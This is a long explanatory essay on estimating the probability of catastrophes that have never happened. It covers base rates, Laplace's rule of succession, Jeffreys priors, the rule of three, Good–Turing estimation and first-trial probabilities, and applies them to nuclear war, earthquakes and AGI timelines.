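# Estimating the risk of technological catastrophes that have never happened

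## What a base rate can say about an event with no precedent

Insurers and engineers usually estimate a risk by counting how often things went wrong in similar cases. This method works poorly when the count is zero. Before August 1945 no atomic bomb had destroyed a city, so an estimate based only on past cases would have been zero, yet atomic bombs destroyed two cities that month. Most people would accept that an event with no precedent can still happen, but it is hard to choose a probability for it. Some critics claim that people who rely on past frequencies choose numbers that are too low when the technology is new.

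### Basic terms

The *base rate* of an event is how often it has occurred among past cases that a forecaster judges similar, and those cases are the *reference class*. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, uses the example of whether Joe Biden would still be president of the United States in November 2024. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run to the end, a base rate of about 84%. But Biden had already served 288 days, so a forecaster could also defend excluding the five presidents who left office sooner than that, which reduces the class to 53 terms and raises the base rate to about 92%.

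A *trial* is one occasion on which the event could have happened, such as a single presidential term. *Exposure* is the total number of trials, or the length of time, in which the event could have happened. In this example, the exposure is 58 terms. A *zero count* is a record of trials in which the event never happened. For example, nuclear weapons have not been used in war since the bombing of Nagasaki, which gives a zero count with an exposure of more than 80 years.

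The *hazard rate* is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a low hazard rate can produce a high probability over a long period. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and co-workers give this example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

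A *prior* is the probability someone assigns before taking evidence into account, and a *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the hazard rate of nuclear war is 5% a year or 0.1% a year, and then lives through 25 years without one. The chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower. The probability of the higher rate therefore falls from a prior of 50% to a posterior of about 22%, a real but modest change for 25 years of evidence. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know from a single run of history whether the true risk between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

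A forecaster takes the *outside view* by relying on the record of similar cases, and the *inside view* by reasoning from the causes at work in the particular case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes the origin of this distinction in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of work, the members privately wrote down how much longer a finished draft would take. Their estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years, but the book took eight more. After collecting the estimates, Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's.

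A base rate can depend on which events are counted as similar. The forecasting course describes an article that placed Donald Trump in 2016 among candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because of Trump's polling. Widening the class can produce a count above zero. Most cities have no terrorist attack in a given year, but there are many attacks across thousands of cities. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky described using data on some 50,000 attacks in about 12,000 cities to predict, from one year's data, how many attacks would occur the next year in cities that had seen few or none. The predictions were close to the actual numbers. Orlitsky argued that nothing similar is possible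 for nuclear war, a single event that either happens or does not. A forecaster can still state a probability for nuclear war, but has no large set of similar events to check it against.

### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

"Unprecedented" can describe three different situations, and a count of zero is evidence in only one of them, when the event could have happened on each trial and did not. Nuclear war since 1945 is an example. If the probability of a war is p each year, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. A long run of years without a war is therefore evidence against high values of p.

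Other events were impossible until a technology existed. An eighteenth century without atomic bombings was certain however readily states would use such weapons once they had them, so it is no evidence about that readiness. The relevant record before Hiroshima covers only about three weeks, starting with the first test explosion in July 1945. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* applies this point to forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. It counts failures only from a "regime start-time", because failure to build AGI before then "tells us very little" about the chance of success afterwards. Where to start counting can be a matter of judgment. The natural date is 1956, when AI research began as a field, but Davidson also tries 2000, on the argument that serious attempts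 had to wait until enough computing power to match a human brain became affordable.

Nobody can have counted an event that nobody had thought of, and the lack of a count doesn't show whether the event is rare or common. Kahneman's team had never considered that it might fail to finish its textbook, although two in five comparable teams had failed. The outside view partly solves this problem, because a forecaster can count outcomes without listing their causes. No one had planned for the divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies that delayed the textbook, but Fox's figures for other teams already included the effect of whatever mishaps those teams had met. This works only if there are comparable finished cases to consult, and a new technology may not have any.

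### Building a technology and suffering a catastrophe from it

The probability that a technology causes a catastrophe by some date is the probability that people build it in time, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to catastrophe. The two probabilities have separate records, because the zero count for building ends when the technology first works, and exposure to its dangers starts only then. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of building the technology and a 1% chance of catastrophe once it is built, the total is 0.8%. Raising the chance of building it to 100% would raise the total only to 1%, while a tenfold error in the chance of catastrophe would change the total tenfold.

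Forecasts of the risk from AI differ widely. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, put it at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI would very likely be developed, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), so most of the eightfold gap must come from different views of what would happen once it exists. The institute later found a much wider gap, 20% against 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but it had chosen the 22 participants because they disagreed about the danger.

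The same separation appears in older forecasts about nuclear weapons. In 1997, Tetlock asked 34 forecasters how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons and how likely anyone was to use one in combat. Answers to the two questions were nearly unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. Forecasters who feared nuclear war tended instead to think that deterrence is fragile. Expecting nuclear weapons to spread was therefore a different belief from expecting their use, though with so few forecasters a modest link could have gone undetected.

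Evidence that experts wrongly doubted a technology would work is therefore not evidence about whether experts underrate the harm it will do.

### What a surprise proves

Events correctly rated at 1% should happen about once in every hundred forecasts. In a hundred such forecasts, if they are independent, there is a 63.4% chance that at least one of the events happens. When an event rated at 1% does happen, that is some evidence against the forecaster, because the event would have been ten times as likely if its true chance were 10%. It isn't proof, and the evidence is weaker if someone picked the case because it was surprising.

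In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) measured how badly selecting cases by their outcome can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large, 2.51 against 0.64. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average error was smaller, 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues conclude that if critics examine forecasts only after a disaster, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Their remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said beforehand rather than by what happened.

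Grouping events by their forecast probability is also a way to check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. To show that forecasters systematically give probabilities that are too low, a critic needs many comparable forecasts, collected without regard to outcome, in which the events happen more often than predicted. Rare events require a large number of forecasts because, even among a hundred correct forecasts of 1%, three or more of the events will occur by luck about 8% of the time.

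Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) comes close to this standard. It covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of the later book *Superforecasting*. Events that the experts had declared impossible or nearly so happened 15% of the time, and more than a quarter of the "sure things" failed to happen, as *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports. Overconfident experts would be expected to make both kinds of error whichever way they leaned, because a forecast of zero can only be too low and a forecast of 100% can only be too high. The 15% alone therefore doesn't show that they tended to underrate the unexpected.

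A better test for bias compares the average forecast with how often the events happened. The study of long-range forecasts did this with several thousand judgments from 1988 and 1997. Over 25 years, forecasts that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers were on average 6 percentage points too high, against a base rate of 12%. Forecasts of border changes and secessions were 3 points too low, against a base rate of 23%. The forecasts showed no general tendency to underrate change.

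Even this evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The 12% comes from five positive answers to 42 questions, and all five concern just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Had Iran tested a weapon by 2013, the base rate would have been 7 in 42, or about 17%, and nearly all of the apparent overestimate would have disappeared. Respondents also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round very small probabilities down to zero, so their answers could not distinguish 1% from 0.01%.

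### The case for starting from base rates

The argument for starting with the statistics of past cases is that people tend to neglect them. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that forecasts anchored on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner drew similar advice from forecasting tournaments. In an example from their book, quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), a forecaster guessing whether a family has a pet starts with the 62% of American households that own one, and only then considers the details of the family. They advise looking for comparison cases even when an event seems unique, because, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, "uniqueness is a matter of degree". There is some evidence that this helps. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters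 from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (2022), Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues analysed the written reasoning behind 69,263 forecasts and found that the use of comparison classes correlated with accuracy at 0.32, more strongly than any other feature they measured. However, better forecasters did other things differently too. In an experimental study, *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, although comparison classes were only one of ten items on the training checklist. Advocates claim that a well-chosen reference class gives a forecaster roughly the right starting point, which can then be adjusted. For example, one tournament question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, and a forecaster could start from the fact that the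 last known launch was in 2017. When an event has never happened, the forecaster has no earlier case to start from and needs a rule, such as Laplace's rule of succession, for turning the empty record into a probability.

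## Formulas that turn a record of zero into a probability

If an event has occurred s times in n trials, its observed frequency is s/n. If it has never occurred, the frequency is zero, whether n is ten or ten million. Maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, gives the same answer. It picks the value of p, the chance of the event on each trial, that makes the observed record most probable. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n, which is highest when p = 0.

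In a CBC broadcast in June 2013, a supporter of a Canadian gas pipeline called the safety of some of its joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure in them. An opponent answered that the risk could never be zero, only "very small". *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) examines how small such a risk might be. The size matters because risk analysts multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. As Quigley and Revie (2011) point out in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, an estimate of zero removes that harm from the analysis. Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, notes that zero can be very close to the truth in absolute terms while its relative error is infinite. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero is wrong by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but for an accident that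 would kill a million people, it leaves out an average of ten deaths per trial.

### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace got a probability above zero by treating the possible values of p as rival hypotheses, giving more weight to those that made the record more likely, and taking the weighted average. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation), he shows the method with an urn that holds two balls, each either black or white. A ball is drawn, put back, and a second draw made, and both draws are white. The chance of this is 1/4 if only one ball is white and 1 if both are. Laplace gives these two possibilities equal weight at the start, so after the draws their probabilities are 1/5 and 4/5. The chance of white on the third draw is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

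When nothing is known about p, Laplace supposes that it may have "any value from zero to unity", each as likely as any other. This is a uniform prior. For a record of n trials without the event, the calculation has four steps:

1. The prior density is 1 at every value of p between 0 and 1.
2. Each value of p gave the record a probability of (1 − p)^n, so the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^n.
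3. The area under (1 − p)^n between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1). A density must have a total area of 1, so the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n.
4. The chance of the event on the next trial is the average of p under this density, which is (n + 1) times the area under p(1 − p)^n. That area is 1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2), or 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Multiplying by n + 1 leaves 1/(n + 2).

If the event has occurred s times, the same calculation starts from p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) and gives (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which Laplace applied to the sunrise. Counting 1,826,213 days since the earliest recorded history, he put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to 1, though he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should put them far higher. He rejected an earlier rule by the naturalist Buffon, who set the chance of no sunrise after n sunrises at 1/2^n. After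 ten sunrises, Buffon's rule gives 1 in 1,024 and Laplace's gives 1 in 12.

The formula (s + 1)/(n + 2) is also the frequency of the event in a record with two extra trials, one in which the event happened and one in which it did not. Forecasters therefore often describe the rule as adding one virtual success and one virtual failure, where "success" means that the event occurred, even if it is a disaster. With no real trials, the estimate is 1/2. After one trial without the event it is 1/3, after ten it is 8.3%, and after a thousand it is about 0.1%.

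### Changing the virtual counts

The method also works with numbers of virtual successes and failures other than one each. The Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1) and an average of a/(a + b), and the uniform prior is the case a = b = 1. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n trials without the event, changes only the second exponent, so the posterior is Beta(a, b + n). The chance of the event on the next trial is the posterior's average, a/(a + b + n). The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier record of a occurrences in a + b trials, though neither number has to be whole.

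*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from radiology. The standard contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan, causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%). Doctors have tried a new agent on 167 patients without a reaction. Suppose that before the trial they expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits those beliefs, which makes them roughly equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the trial, the estimated risk is 0.042/(28 + 167), or about 0.022%. The rule of succession gives 1/169, or 0.59%, which is about four times the known risk of the old agent.

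When n is much larger than a + b, the formula a/(a + b + n) is close to a/n. After a long record with no catastrophes, the number of virtual failures (b) therefore hardly matters, but halving the number of virtual successes (a) roughly halves the estimate.

The British statistician and geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a widely used rule for choosing a prior that gives the same result on every scale. Uniform priors lack this property. A prior that is uniform over p is not uniform over p² or over the odds p/(1 − p), so two people who both try to express ignorance can get different answers by describing the same chance on different scales. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a trial distinguishes between neighbouring values of p. For a trial with two outcomes, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)).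 Its square root is p^(−1/2) (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is the shape of a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Putting a = b = 1/2 into the general formula gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n empty trials. Information theorists call this formula the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator and use it to predict the next symbol in a message because, for long messages, it minimises the worst-case loss from not knowing the symbol frequencies in advance.

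Jeffreys's estimate also starts at 1/2, but after one trial without a catastrophe it falls to 1/4, while Laplace's falls only to 1/3. Its two virtual half-trials add up to one trial, compared with Laplace's two, so the real record counts for more. The difference also comes from the prior's U-shaped density, which peaks near 0 and 1. A record with no catastrophes nearly eliminates the upper peak and leaves the lower one. Reducing a and b further lowers the estimate, and at a = b = 0 it equals the observed frequency of zero.

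These formulas can also be used to work out how much an estimate should change when the event first happens. If that is on the nth trial, the plain frequency jumps from zero to 1/n. The rule of succession gives 2/(n + 2), about double its previous estimate, and Jeffreys's formula gives 1.5/(n + 1), about triple. Cook imagines someone who has seen 100,000 dogs, only one of them with two tails. Under Jeffreys's prior, the chance that a dog has two tails then has a 95% interval from about 1 to 47 in a million, so a single case still leaves a lot of uncertainty. Quigley and Revie warn against using a special formula only when the count is zero and the plain frequency otherwise, because switching methods after seeing the data can produce incoherent estimates. For example, an analyst might replace zero failures with one as a precaution, and would then estimate 1/n both for a part that has never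 failed in n trials and for a part that has failed once.

### An upper bound

Doctors and engineers often report the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with the record. They usually count a risk p as compatible if n trials would pass without a failure at least 5% of the time. The highest such p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval that starts at zero.

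Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Painsky (2022) derives it this way in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. The approximation is too high for short records. At n = 10 it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 25.9%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule for more than 30 patients, addressing surgeons who report series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above about 5% with 95% confidence.

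| Rule | Formula after n empty trials | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain frequency | 0/n | 0% | 0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(n + 1) | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| 95% upper bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 25.9% | 3.0% |

The bound is much higher than the estimates because it is the highest value of p that still fits the record acceptably. If the true chance were 3%, a hundred trials would pass without the event only about 5% of the time, and every lower value of p fits the record better. "95% confidence" does not automatically mean a 95% probability that p is below the bound, since such a probability requires a prior. Cook calls the rule robust because both Bayesian and non-Bayesian arguments lead to it, but Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common default priors, including the uniform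 prior, agree with it. Under Jeffreys's prior, p has a 95% probability of being below about 1.9/n.

Using the bound as a best estimate can also make a calculation less cautious. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when a blood test in an experimental screening programme suggested that Smith's newborn daughter had a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended partly on the test's false-positive rate, and no false positives had been recorded. A rate of zero would have implied that she was certainly ill. The rule of three gives a rate of 3/13,000, and since only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder, her chance of having it comes out at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on medical advice, which gave a false-positive rate of 1/14,000 and a chance of about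 5%. The rule of three had overstated the false-positive rate and so made the illness look less likely.

Combining several bounds also makes the result more pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a machine fails if any of its ten parts fails, and each part has passed 100 independent tests. The upper bound on each part's failure rate is 3.0%, and combining the ten bounds gives about 26% for the machine. But the chance that all the parts pass all their tests equals the chance that the machine works 100 times in a row, so the bound for the machine is also 3.0%. Combining the parts' bounds overstates it almost ninefold.

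Replacing the 5% with a higher figure turns the bound into something closer to a best estimate. One method from explosives testing solves (1 − p)^n = 0.5, which gives about 0.69/n. Quigley and Revie argue for 2/3 instead of 0.5, which gives about 1/(2.5n), and call the common alternatives too pessimistic. Laplace's estimate is about 2.5 times theirs after a long record, and the rule of three is 7.4 times theirs. They reached 2/3 by minimizing the worst-case error in the chance that a repeat of the trials would produce no more events than before. But applying the same criterion directly to p gives 0.5/(1 + √n) after an empty record. At n = 100 that is 4.5%, over ten times their own estimate of 0.4%. They reject this version because it performs badly when p is small, which is reasonable, but it means the criterion alone didn't settle the answer.

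### Longer periods and continuous time

A forecaster usually wants to know the chance of an event over several future trials. Under Laplace's rule, after n trials without the event, the chance that the next trial also passes without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the record becomes n + 1 trials without the event, and the chance for the trial after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3). Multiplying m of these fractions together cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

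After ten years without an event, for example, the chance of at least one in the next ten is 10/21, or 48%. Treating the eleventh year's estimate of 1/12 as a fixed annual risk gives 58%. This is too high, because each further year without an event would be evidence that the risk is lower.

Nuclear weapons have not been used in war in the 81 years since Nagasaki. Laplace's rule therefore gives a probability of 1/83, or 1.2%, that they will be used in the next year and 10/92, or 10.9%, that they will be used in the next ten. The probability reaches 50% after n + 1 more trials, which here means 82 years, and approaches 1 over a long enough period. Using the rule means assuming from the start that the event will eventually happen, because the uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero.

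Nuclear war has no natural unit of trial, and Laplace's rule gives different answers for a record counted in years and one counted in days. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence by dividing time into ever shorter trials. If an event has not happened during a time T, and T is divided into N equal trials, then a further time t contains Nt/T trials of the same length. Laplace's formula gives the probability of the event in that further time as (Nt/T)/(N + Nt/T + 1). As N grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible, and the result approaches t/(T + t). For nuclear weapons over the next ten years, with T = 81 years, this is 10/91, or 11.0%, almost the same as with yearly trials because the record is long.

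The same formula follows from working with the hazard rate directly. If the rate is λ, the chance of no event during a further time t is e^(−λt). Sevilla and Erdil first tried a prior proportional to 1/λ, because it stays the same whether time is in days or years. After an empty record of length T, this prior gives the event no chance of ever happening, just as the plain frequency does. Adding one virtual success solves the problem. The posterior density for λ becomes Te^(−λT), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives T/(T + t) for the chance of no event.

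The formula also applies when the record starts with an occurrence. Sevilla and Erdil advise against counting that event if the forecaster chose to start the record at it, because the record would then contain the event whatever the true rate was. The bombing of Nagasaki therefore doesn't count in the 81-year record. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more had been seven years before they wrote, and seven and a half years remained until 2030. Using only that date, the formula gave a 7.5/14.5, or 52%, chance of another before 2030. Extending the record back to 2010, which added two earthquakes, raised the chance to 62%.

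Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is unsuitable when T is much shorter than t, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Both can easily be true of a new technology. One year after a technology is introduced, the rule gives an accident that hasn't happened yet a 50% chance of happening in the second year and a 91% chance within the next ten years. Few people would accept such figures for a catastrophe from an ordinary new machine. If relying on base rates makes people underestimate the risks of new technologies, this formula can't be the reason, because it overestimates risk when the record is short.

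### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

All the formulas so far require someone to name the event in advance. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method that does not, and gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, who had suggested its central formula. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) shows that, after a random sample of N animals, the probability that the next animal belongs to a species not yet in the sample is approximately n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of species that appear exactly once.

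Suppose a factory has recorded 20 accidents: eight pipe leaks, five pump failures, three valve failures, two electrical fires, one accident caused by lightning and one caused by a forklift truck. Two of the 20 accidents have a cause that appears only once, so the chance that the next accident will have a new cause is about 2/20, or 10%.

Shuffling the 20 accidents shows why this works. The last accident has a new cause only if that cause appears nowhere else in the record. Two of the 20 accidents have such a cause, so the last accident is new in a tenth of all shuffles. The exact version uses a sample with one more observation. A kind with frequency p is missing from the first N observations and then appears in the next one with probability p(1 − p)^N. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in N + 1 observations is the sum of (N + 1)p(1 − p)^N over all kinds, so dividing it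 by N + 1 gives exactly the average chance that the next observation is of a new kind. The only approximation is to replace this expected number with the number of kinds that appear once in the actual sample, so the estimate is unreliable when that number is small, as it is in the factory.

Good tried the method on 385 chess games from the *British Chess Magazine* of 1951, counting two openings as the same if each player's first three moves matched. Of the 174 different openings, 126 appeared only once, so the chance that the next game would have a new opening was about 126/385, or 33%. In a sample of 43,989 words from American newspapers, the chance that the next word would be new was under 7%.

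The 33% is the combined probability of all the missing openings. To get their average probability, Good would have needed to divide it by the number of missing openings, which the sample doesn't show. In the factory, if there are five other possible causes of accidents, their average chance is 2%. If there are a thousand, it is 0.01%. The record of 20 accidents fits both cases, and even the right average would not reveal the chance of a particular cause, such as an earthquake. The method can therefore give a probability that something unprecedented will happen, including things nobody has thought of, but not the probability of a specific catastrophe that someone has named. Even then, it needs a large sample of comparable events and a future that resembles that sample.

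Laplace's method can assign a probability to each unseen kind, but only if someone supplies the total number of kinds. With k kinds, it adds one virtual observation of each, so a kind missing from n observations gets a probability of 1/(n + k). In *Good–Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, Gale and Sampson warn that adding small numbers like this can give wildly inaccurate estimates. They found that a version of Good and Turing's method did better on language data. In the chess games, for example, Good made a rough estimate, which he did not trust, of 1,132 openings in all. Adding one game for each would raise the estimated chance of a new opening from 33% to 63%.

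An upper bound can also be too low if someone chooses which event to ask about after seeing what is missing from the record. Painsky uses the example of 58 new cancer cases in 2006 among Māori women and girls under 30 in New Zealand. The health ministry's study distinguished 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not appear among these cases. For one type chosen in advance, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% of cases. The traditional correction gives 95% confidence about all the missing types at once by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error by 75, which raises the bound to about 13%. Painsky derived a bound that does not depend on the number of types, and for 58 cases it is about 9%.

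## Why the same record can give very different probabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that holds at least one black ball, meaning an invention that would destroy civilization. Engler and Fischer (2024) argue in *Drawing blanks and winning* that if this picture is right, someone needs to assess the risk. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. After n draws without one, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m draws will be black. It is not obvious what counts as a draw when the balls are inventions, so the table applies the rule to the next hundred years under four definitions of a draw.

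| One draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| A year since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28.5% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 61.7% |
| $1 billion of world output since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90.5% |

Counting every year since farming began assumes that a year in 8000 BC was as likely to produce a black ball as a year is now. Starting in 1750 leaves out the long period when people invented little, but it still assumes that a black ball was as likely in 1760 as in 2026. The chance rises from 1% to 28.5% only because the second count omits 9,750 harmless years.

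Counting years of human life assumes that each person is equally likely to make the fatal invention in any year. The population has grown so much that a century with ten billion people would contain more years of life than the whole period since 1750. Counting output assumes that the rate of invention rises in proportion to the economy. This probably overstates the risk, since a country can make twice as many cars without inventing anything. Counting output also requires an economic forecast. The 90.5% assumes growth of 2% a year. With no growth the result would be about 75%, and with 3% growth about 95%.

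The size of the unit makes almost no difference here. Counting output in trillions of dollars instead of billions also gives 90.5%. When both counts are large, the result depends only on the ratio of future exposure to past exposure, which is 1 to 100 in the first row and nearly 10 to 1 in the last.

All four versions also assume that people can tell at once which colour they have drawn. Nuclear weapons count as a white ball because they have not destroyed civilization, but they still could. The urn model combines the chance of making an invention with the chance that it later causes a catastrophe. A record without catastrophes is better evidence about inventions that would cause one quickly than about those that would take longer.

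### The prior hidden in a unit of time

The size of the time unit matters when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had a seismograph for ten years and no earthquakes. One seismologist treats the decade as a single trial, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. A colleague treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%, for the same period.

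They disagree because they started with different priors. The first seismologist gave an earthquake a 50% chance in the first decade. The second gave it a 50% chance in the first year alone. If that year was quiet, the chance of another quiet year was 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The chance of ten quiet years was 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11, so this seismologist began by assuming that an earthquake within the decade was ten times as likely as not. The same calculation for shorter units gives these results:

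| One trial | Chance of an earthquake in the first decade, before any data | Chance in the second decade, after a quiet first |
|---|---|---|
| A decade | 50% | 33.3% |
| A year | 90.9% | 47.6% |
| A month | 99.2% | 49.8% |
| A day | 99.97% | 50.0% |

Sevilla and Erdil's rule, t/(T + t), gives 50%, which the last column approaches as the unit shrinks. But its hidden prior is more extreme than any in the table, because the chance it gives to an earthquake in the first decade approaches 100%. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend choosing a better prior when there is background information about how long such events take to occur.

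### Starting below 50%

Davidson objects to Laplace's rule because it gives every event a 50% chance on the first trial. With yearly trials from 1956, it would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, as people already knew in 1956. An estimate that starts too high also stays too high after it is adjusted for the years of failure. Davidson gives the example of someone who hears that a building has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for about another month, ignoring how long other buildings last.

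The remedy is to choose a lower first-trial probability, using reference classes or common sense. Setting this probability to 1/M is equivalent to adding one virtual success and M − 1 virtual failures, and the estimate after N trials without the event is 1/(N + M). Laplace's rule is the case M = 2. Suppose a traveller sees no rain in the first ten days in an unfamiliar country. The traveller's estimate of the daily chance of rain falls to 1/12 if it started at 1/2, but only to 1/60 if it started at 1/50.

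| Trials without the event | First-trial probability 1/2 | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 0.91% | 0.099% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.50% | 0.091% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.091% | 0.050% |

The estimate halves after M empty trials. Until then it depends mostly on the first-trial probability, and once N is much larger than M, it depends mostly on the record. Davidson's criticism therefore matters most for new technologies and hardly at all for activities that have gone on for thousands of years.

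A first-trial probability of 1/M also means a 50% chance that the event happens within the first M − 1 trials. Forecasters can therefore choose M more naturally, by asking how long they would expect to wait. This also solves the problem of units, because they can fix the chance over a long period and work out the first-trial probability for any convenient unit. The seismologist who counted years could have started with a 1/11 chance of an earthquake in the first year, which gives a 50% chance over the first decade. After ten quiet years, the chance for the next ten would then be 10/30, the same answer the colleague who counted decades got.

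A forecaster must also decide how fast to change the estimate as trials pass without success. With v virtual successes instead of one, the estimate becomes 1/(M + N/v). If the first-trial probability is 1/100 (M = 100) and 50 years pass without success (N = 50), one virtual success gives 1/150, a tenth of a virtual success gives 1/600, and ten give 1/105. Davidson thought 1/600 was too large a change, because 50 years of failure are not very surprising with a 1 in 100 chance each year, and preferred to use between half a virtual success and one. Davidson had no data for this choice and relied on what seemed reasonable.

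Lowering the first-trial probability risks making it too low, and trials without the event cannot correct that error. They can only reduce an estimate, so they gradually correct a starting point that is too high. If a forecaster starts at one in a million for a catastrophe whose true chance is one in a hundred, the estimate will not rise until the catastrophe happens.

### First-trial probabilities for AGI

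Davidson's report, published in 2021 by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had done so by the end of 2020. It did not cover whether AGI would cause a catastrophe. If each of the 64 years since 1956 counts as one failure, Laplace's rule gives a 16/81 chance, or about 20%, of success in the next 16 years.

Davidson looked at four reference classes to find a better first-trial probability. The most relevant was ambitious technology that an established scientific field is trying to build. Davidson listed 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. A conservative estimate that allowed for those failures was a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which corresponds to a first-year probability of about 1/300. An optimistic estimate, a 50% chance within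 50 years, gave 1/50.

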